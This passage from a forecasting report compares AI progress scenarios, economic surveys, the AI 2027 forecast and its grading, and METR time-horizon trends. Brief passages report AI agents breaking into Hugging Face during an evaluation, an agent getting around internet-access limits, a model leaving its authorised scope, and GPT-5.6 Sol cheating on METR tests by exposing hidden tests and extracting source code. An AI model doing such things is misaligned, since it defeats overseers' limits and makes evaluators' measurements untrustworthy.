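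The descriptions alone don't determine which scenario is right, because AI's abilities could fall between two of them. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. An AI system that reliably completes six-week jobs, but less well than the best freelancers, would exceed the moderate description but not meet the rapid one.

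Bouchard read the first panellist's explanation and wrote that she does not consider METR's graph evidence of anything significant about AGI. One of her reasons is that succeeding half the time, or even 95% of the time, is different from succeeding as often as a competent person. She also thinks AGI would have to learn from few examples, keep learning while in use, and make complex long-term plans, none of which is the same as completing longer tasks.

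If METR's trend continues to 2030, both panellists will have been right about it, but one may still vote for the moderate scenario and the other for the rapid one. Its continuation would therefore give an observer almost no help in choosing between them. Bouchard could accept the measurements and still deny that AGI is any closer. Only a break in the trend would count against either panellist, and it would count against both.

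The panellists disagreed about past progress much as they did about future progress. One who expected slow progress saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. One who expected rapid progress called the last three years "qualitatively immense". Another thought the moderate scenario was already achievable in 2025 if companies properly combined their existing technology, but was less sure about the robots.

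Robotics was the limitation panellists agreed on most. One panellist, a roboticist, expected sensors and communication delays to hold robots back however good their "brain" was. A mixed result is therefore quite likely, because each scenario describes both what AI can do on a computer and what it can do in a kitchen.

### What rapid progress would do to the economy

Economic figures might seem a better way to settle the matter than a vote. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like LEAP's to survey expectations for the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

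The economists gave slow progress by 2030 an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Here too, participants had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, but Karger and colleagues report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A participant who doubted the panel's judgment should have given one probability that the panel would choose a scenario and a different probability that the scenario would happen.

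All groups expected the economy to grow faster if progress is rapid, but not by much:

| Median forecast of annual growth | Overall, five years to 2030 | If rapid, five years to 2030 | If rapid, five years to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist thinks that machines could surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030 yet add less than one percentage point to annual US economic growth, which had averaged about 2.4% over the previous five years. The economists most often explained this by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some other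 economists have discussed growth of around 30% a year, but no group's median forecast came near that.

Economic growth would therefore be a poor substitute for the panel's vote. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and found a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points if AI progress is rapid and 1.36 if it is slow or moderate. If the two combined forecasts are treated as roughly normal distributions centred on 3.4% and 2.4% respectively, growth of 4% a year would favour rapid progress by only about 1.3:1. Growth of 2.4% would favour slow or moderate progress by about 1.7:1, so an economy that looks much as it did in 2025 would be only weak evidence against rapid progress.

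Karger and colleagues also wanted to know what economists disagree about. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic future is mostly about how capable AI will become, and not about economics. To test this, they measured how much the possible outcomes vary when one picks a scenario at random, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from that forecaster's range. They divided the variance of US growth in the five years to 2030 into four parts:

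| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is almost entirely disagreement about what AI would do to the economy, which is about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur. This contradicts Cunningham. Even if every panellist chose the rapid scenario in the 2030 vote, most of the economists' disagreement about growth would remain.

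But the last figure in the table is tiny mainly because these economists expect the scenario to make little difference to growth. They disagree considerably about how likely rapid progress is, with a quarter giving it 20% or more and a quarter giving it 6.7% or less. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. For people who think it would add 20 points, the same move raises expected growth by 2.7 points, so disagreement among them about which scenario will occur would be very important. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views held in the AI industry.

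Karger and colleagues also mention that different economists may have imagined different machines when they read "rapid", in which case some of the 16.1% would be disagreement about AI after all. They doubt that this matters much, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Another weakness is that only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and the results were adjusted for experience and continent.

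When LEAP's panellists answered similar questions in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than these participants had. But their economic forecasts were nearly the same, as one would expect if most people think rapid progress would change growth only a little.

### A mixed result

One LEAP panellist expected rapid progress in most fields but not in robotics. The panellist also predicted that AI would be remarkably good at some tasks but have surprising blind spots in closely related ones, and that people would argue about its progress, finding evidence for whichever view they already held.

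Suppose everyone on the panel agrees about what AI can do by December 2030. It outperforms every freelance programmer and bookkeeper, as in the rapid scenario. As in the moderate scenario, its novels need ordinary editing, and automated laboratories are making fast but incremental advances. As in the slow scenario, robotaxis still can't drive through heavy snow that a human driver could handle, and household robots unload dishwashers slowly in some kitchens.

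The panellists still have to decide how much each fact matters. One might weight each kind of work by how much people earn from it, so programming would count for a lot. A roboticist might refuse to call progress rapid while a machine struggles to clear a table. Someone else might care only about research, because faster research could speed up everything else. Suppose 35% of the panellists vote for rapid, 45% for moderate and 20% for slow.

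This would settle who had predicted the vote well. If A had given the institute 40% for rapid, 45% for moderate and 15% for slow, her squared errors would add up to 50. If B had given it 5%, 60% and 35%, his would add up to 1,350. But those figures are close to what A and B believe about AI progress itself. B could have foreseen a divided panel and answered 30%, 45% and 25%, while still giving rapid progress a probability of 5%, and his errors would also have added up to 50. A bad score might only mean that B had reported his beliefs about AI progress instead of predicting the panel's vote.

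The vote would not settle whether progress was rapid, because A could point to the more than a third of experts who agree with her, and B to the nearly two thirds who do not. The moderate scenario would have won the most votes, but even if both accepted it as the outcome, the evidence would favour B's original forecast by only about 1.3:1.

A 90% vote for rapid would be much more useful. B would have little reason to call the outcome anything else, and the evidence would favour A's forecast by 8:1.

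The institute could learn more from a mixed result by also asking the panel for separate verdicts on programming, research, writing, driving and robots. If A and B agreed on all five, they would know that their remaining disagreement was about how much robots should count, which no further test of AI could settle.

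## AI 2027, its critics and the grading of a scenario

LEAP's panellists will have to match everything AI can do in 2030 to one of three short descriptions. A forecast is easier to check if it describes events in order, with dates and figures, so that readers can compare each part with what happened as its date passes. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and have since graded it in public. But most of the predictions they have been able to grade so far are ones their critics shared.

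### The scenario as a list of dates

AI 2027's lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the group calls itself the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or sum a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, reaches 85% |
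| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind |
| Early 2026 | AI begins to automate coding |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power |
| During 2026 | The leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion. By December, AI makes the software side of AI research go 1.9 times as fast |
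| Early 2027 | AI can do all of the coding |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans |

The story has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

The authors did not think superintelligence by the end of 2027 was more likely than not. A note they added later explains that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. (Timeline forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, so the median comes after the peak.) According to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Alexander had subtitled his announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's own median for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030.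 One of the authors, commenting on a sceptic's post called *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that result will favour a sceptic who gave it 99% over this author by only 1.2 to 1.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the story vivid and compares parts of it to a thriller. Vivid detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true as a whole. Lifland accepts this in the AXRP interview but says specific possibilities are still worth working through, including unlikely ones.

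### A normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They argue that inventing better AI methods, building useful products, adopting those products and reorganising work around them are separate steps, each with its own delays. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital will want evidence from its own wards before it trusts the next tool, and faster computers do little to speed up collecting that evidence.

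A benchmark score measures only the first of these steps. A model's score on a test of legal knowledge could rise from 40% to 90% in a year without any law firm changing how many lawyers it employs, because lawyers spend little of their time answering test questions and the firm is still liable for mistakes. Slow diffusion is therefore compatible with very fast gains on benchmarks. For 2025 to 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies rising scores, popular products and an economy that looks much as it did before, though they give few dates or figures.

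An ordinary-looking economy in 2027 would also be weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view. He expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. In the scenario this happens inside one company, so it doesn't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. When he and Narayanan debated in June 2025, Limitless Podcast summarised Narayanan's view as being that AI is powerful but controllable and will be slow to reshape society. The two men's predictions about society could both hold until very shortly before an explosion.

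The important question is whether AI research has delays that faster coding cannot remove. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines, thinks it may. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027*, its forecasters take superhuman coders seriously but consider them less likely than Kokotajlo's team does. They point out that some experiments take weeks or months to run, however quickly someone writes the code.

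In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that most benchmarks would soon saturate and that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Anyone who cites near-perfect test scores against Narayanan, or an economy little changed by AI against Kokotajlo, is therefore citing an outcome both men expected.

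### How the authors graded 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. Its main measure is the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means events are keeping up and 50% means they are moving half as fast. If a milestone was due in 12 months and took 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, so it happened at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

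AI 2027 predicted some quantities more accurately than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves is used for the prediction. There are two curves because the graph the team first published contained an error.

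Averaging by category, the project got between 58% and 66%, and it reported about 65% overall. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred averaging by category, despite the lower result, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and Kokotajlo put his own figure at about 75%.

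Some of that rise may come from a change in what the AI Futures Project graded. For the August figure, it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing.

Research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up AI development, received the lowest of the early grades, 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors says this score mostly reflects a revised estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, the authors had not seen a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. They now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that it reached the level they had originally given for the beginning of the year only at the end. The grade therefore shows almost no progress, even though research may have accelerated at a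 reasonable rate from a lower base.

As of August, AI 2027's biggest error was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The authors wonder whether they picked the wrong survey, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. This explanation resembles the excuses Tetlock heard from political experts. Unlike most of those experts, the authors published a numerical grade alongside their explanation, so readers can use the grade even if they reject the explanation.

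AI 2027's predictions without numbers were mostly on pace by its writers' own grading, but some were easy to get right. The writers admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. The scenario's misses include its predictions that China would merge its AI projects, which has not happened, and about the gap between the leading American companies, which was only zero to two months at the start of 2026.

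### How each side can read the grade

The simplest way to use the grade is to stretch the scenario. From its publication to the start of 2027, when AI takes over coding, is 21 months, and superintelligence comes a year later, after 33. Dividing by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
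| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 18% | Start of 2035 | Mid-2040 |

The press has read the grade as evidence against short timelines. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that progress ran at two thirds of the expected pace and concludes that AGI will take longer than the authors thought. But the grade compares events with the scenario, which most of the authors thought was too fast. Lifland's median of 2030 for a superhuman coder implied roughly a third of the scenario's pace. By this crude measure, the graded pace of 65% was nearly twice what he had expected.

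Kokotajlo thinks the world is roughly following his scenario, only more slowly, and he uses the 75% figure as one of several reasons to expect automated coding in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the scenario's dates both for the slower pace and for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff. The project's February estimate, which used a pace of 65%, put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

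On the normal-technology view, the grade covers the wrong things. The last row of the table shows how slowly events would have to move for superintelligence to arrive in 2040, if stretching the scenario were a fair method. But almost no sceptic's view depends on the measured quantities changing that slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. It adds that someone can expect the same scores and still have a long timeline because they think benchmarks reveal less about progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

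An observer might think a pace between 60% and 90% had a 50% chance if an intelligence explosion is coming and a 40% chance if AI is a normal technology. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.25. A pace of 20% or 150% would have been much stronger evidence. Of the graded quantities, research acceleration bears most directly on the dispute but has the worst data. Revenue is some evidence against slow diffusion, since customers have spent more on AI than even AI 2027 predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that buying a tool is only an early step towards reorganising work around it.

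In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that, even after another year of grading, it would still be hard to say with high confidence by December whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he expected. According to his summary, they mainly disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts this chance above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

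If there is no such explosion, an observer who started with even odds would favour Erdil's forecast by at least 0.80/0.50, or 1.6:1. If there is one, she would favour Kokotajlo's by at least 0.50/0.20, or 2.5:1. Either outcome would be fairly weak evidence on one of the largest questions in the field. Kokotajlo and Erdil told Patel that the difference in their probabilities was not huge, and that the world needs a plan on either figure.

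In the transcript, Erdil says "10-20%" and refers to the next three years, which run until November 2029. If he means 10%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 5:1 or more. But an explosion in the summer of 2029 would fall within Erdil's period and after the deadline in Patel's summary. Both forecasters are also predicting a process, not just a result. Erdil doubts a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI research on a roughly fixed supply of chips and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. If superhuman AI arrived in 2028 after companies had built many more chips, he could say he was right about the process.

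Both men have moved towards earlier dates. According to the description of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil, reproduced in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil had a timeline of 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. His median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo earlier gave a 27% chance of AI at the level of top experts by the end of 2028. He now gives more than 50%, which multiplies his odds by at least 2.7. If the same evidence had multiplied Erdil's odds by 2.7 and brought him to 20%, he would have started at about 8%, and the gap between them in log-odds would not have narrowed.

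Patel also asked for predictions about 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If this happens, Erdil's prediction will be correct, but it will hardly count against Kokotajlo, who, in Patel's words, "expects superintelligence next year", because a superintelligence could presumably win at video games too.

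A better test is Kokotajlo's statement that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Suppose Erdil gives this 10%. Full automation by the end of that year would favour Kokotajlo by about 5:1, and its absence would favour Erdil by about 1.8:1. But even if full automation happened, Erdil could still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow. The two would also have to agree on what counts as full automation. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product claimed that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but Anthropic still employed engineers.

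Patel identified another crux that the timing of AI progress will not settle. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how well future AI systems would treat us once they greatly outnumber and outthink us, and about how much it matters that current systems seem mostly nice.

### If someone slows AI down

Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AI would probably be in charge within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Paul Christiano's latest forecast has a similar condition. If there is no slowdown, he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

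In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began making its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some authors had assumed there would be none. It is therefore hard to say exactly what some of their earlier medians meant.

Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues give these dates:

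| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that there will be no Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland gives just under 50%. That outcome would favour Lifland's forecast by almost 5:1, which is stronger evidence than is likely to be available by the end of 2028 for deciding between Kokotajlo and Erdil. But it will count only if people agree that AI progressed as fast as was feasible.

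Companies have already slowed down in some ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause at OpenAI, including training of its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

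A two-week pause can't explain why a forecast missed by a year, though a pause with no fixed end might. People could also disagree about whether such pauses are deliberate slowdowns. Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, thinks the need to make AI systems reliable and aligned could be what holds up automated coding. On that view, a company that stops because it can't trust its agents has hit a technical limit. The forecast's condition that no one deliberately slows down still holds, so a forecast of fast progress can fail. Someone else could say the company chose to stop when it could have continued, so the forecast never applied.

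Suppose Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 if nobody slows AI down, and Erdil's gives 20%. If a severe slowdown would cut these chances to 5% and 2%, then seeing no explosion after such a slowdown would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.98, or 0.97, and we would learn almost nothing about who was right. If an observer thinks there is an even chance that the slowdown was severe enough to matter, the ratio is about 0.81. A dispute about whether AI was slowed down could therefore remove most of the little evidence that a miss provides.

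A slowdown may itself be evidence that Kokotajlo was right about the danger, if governments and companies would act only when an intelligence explosion looked close. It would be much weaker evidence if they would also act after a few embarrassing break-ins.

Christiano and Kokotajlo are also working to prevent the condition on which their forecasts depend. This is reasonable given their beliefs, but if they succeed, their forecasts will go untested. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Kokotajlo's team has published a plan for changing the ending of its own scenario, and he discusses the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

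A forecaster can prevent some of this by writing the condition more precisely. "As fast as is technically feasible" is hard to check, because a company could nearly always have spent more or taken greater risks. A better condition might void the forecast only if a named auditor confirms that at least two of the three leading developers used less than half of their available training computers for six months, for stated safety or legal reasons. Shorter pauses could move the deadline back by the time lost. The condition should also specify whether a pause caused by a model's own behaviour counts. The forecaster can then give a probability for a slowdown and a second forecast for that case, so that some prediction applies either way.

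### What would change their minds

In its February grading, the AI Futures Project listed the evidence it would watch during 2026: studies of how much AI speeds up research, company revenues and valuations, METR's time horizon, and other benchmarks. The scenario gives figures for some of these, but few separate the two views well. For example, a normal technology could also earn its leading developer $55 billion a year. A speed-up of 1.9 times in the software side of research would be stronger evidence if anyone could measure it reliably, but the sources Kokotajlo consulted in August gave estimates ranging from 1.04 to 4 times for coding alone.

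Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the joint article that strong AGI, if someone built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Such a deployment would decide between the two views, but too late to help anyone forecast it.

Their original essay contains an earlier test, a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Kokotajlo's superintelligence would presumably outperform them at both. Elections would be a slow test, because Grimmer and colleagues calculated that it could take decades to tell good presidential forecasters from mediocre ones. Questions about wars, treaties and sanctions come up much more often, so they would give a quicker answer.

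The sceptic whose post drew the comment about the 80th percentile expects, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened, AI will still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and it will not be meaningfully improving itself. The commenter from *AI 2027* agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions in his median case, so they will not count for much against him if they come true.

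The sceptic's predictions could still count against the sceptic if they fail, provided people can agree that they failed. Anyone who found the Hugging Face attack scary could already say the first prediction was wrong, while the sceptic might call the attack an ordinary security failure. The prediction about self-improvement is closest to what the two camps disagree about, but "meaningfully" is vague enough that each camp can decide for itself how much improvement counts.

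## METR's time horizon and the curves drawn through it

*AI 2027* and several LEAP panellists based forecasts on the same graph, which shows METR's time horizon for successive AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. People who accept every point on the graph can still draw trends through the points that differ by a factor of more than 10,000 by the end of 2031.

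### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

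Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The other fitted number, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

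Suppose a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about one hour, which is the model's time horizon. It crosses 80% at about 12 minutes.

A one-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average, and reliability varies from task to task. On tasks near its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help only with the last group.

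### Which years to include

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The change of tasks accounts for some of this speed-up. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

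The table below extends each trend from METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019–2025) | 36 hours | 2.5 months | 8 years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 68 hours | 1.6 years | 540 years |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 156 hours | 23 years | 116,000 years |

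The last column only illustrates how far the trends diverge. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, and it is hard to imagine a task like that taking one person 540 years. But even the 2028 figures would fit very different timelines. An AI with a horizon of 2.5 months might replace a contractor on many projects, while one with a horizon of 23 years could do a large part of a career's work.

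The choice of years matters more than errors in the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, though a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. On the 131-day trend, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used better programmers for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time itself.

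### Exponential or faster

The time horizon doubles at a fixed interval on an exponential trend, but on a faster-than-exponential trend each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon can become infinite by a definite date.

Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially. They argue that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. One of Todd's readers objected that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't therefore run a project that lasts for years. That is a good reason not to assume that an AI that can do shorter tasks can also do long ones. But Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists,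 growth must become faster than exponential at some point, though this could happen in 2028 or 2060.

A small acceleration is hard to notice at first. Suppose the horizon has the same starting point of 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling takes 131 days, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together would then take 1,310 days (131/0.1), so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. If every doubling took 131 days, the horizon would be only about six years by then.

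At the end of 2026, however, the accelerating trend gives a time horizon of 80 hours and the constant one 68. METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell these apart. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR has stressed that its staff mean it when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". If errors of that size are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a measurement of exactly 80 hours would favour the accelerating trend by only about 1.03:1. By the end of 2027, the accelerating trend gives ten months and the constant one just under three. An equally precise measurement of ten months would favour acceleration by about 7:1, if METR had tasks long enough to make it.

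METR compared several curves on the models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR sees no reason to use an S-shaped curve, because growth hasn't slowed, but it acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. The steeper growth since 2024 could be continuing acceleration, a single switch to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models.

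Even a clear jump wouldn't show which of these is right. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of the trend in spring 2026, Todd considered four explanations: the result was a fluke, Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training computation that it couldn't keep repeating, AI was learning general skills for long tasks, or AI was making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two most plausible but couldn't rule out the last two, which are the only ones that would suggest the acceleration will continue.

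The trend could also bend because the horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. There could be another such stretch among tasks of 100 hours or more, in which case the horizon would rise sharply without AI improving any faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but it does not guarantee the same growth on tasks that nobody has yet tried.

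### Where the measurements gave out

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its longest tasks took about 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and the three doubling times in the table imply a horizon of 15 to 19 hours for it. Todd had predicted about 40 hours from its results on other tests. All of these figures fall within the interval, so the most discussed result of the spring gave almost no evidence about which trend was right.

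In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol sometimes used trial submissions to expose hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and another treatment gives 71 hours.

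By late June, the trends in the table would put a leading model at between 19 and 36 hours. Sol was therefore either behind all of them or well ahead of all of them, depending on the scoring rule. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Neither extreme is a good measure of what Sol can do. A model that has found the answer hasn't shown that it could do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR itself did not think Sol was far above the best existing models. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.)

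### How long a task an automated coder must manage

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to decide what horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's data to predict when its main milestone, the Automated Coder, would arrive. Lifland and colleagues now say this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the model's predictions can change enormously depending on the answer.

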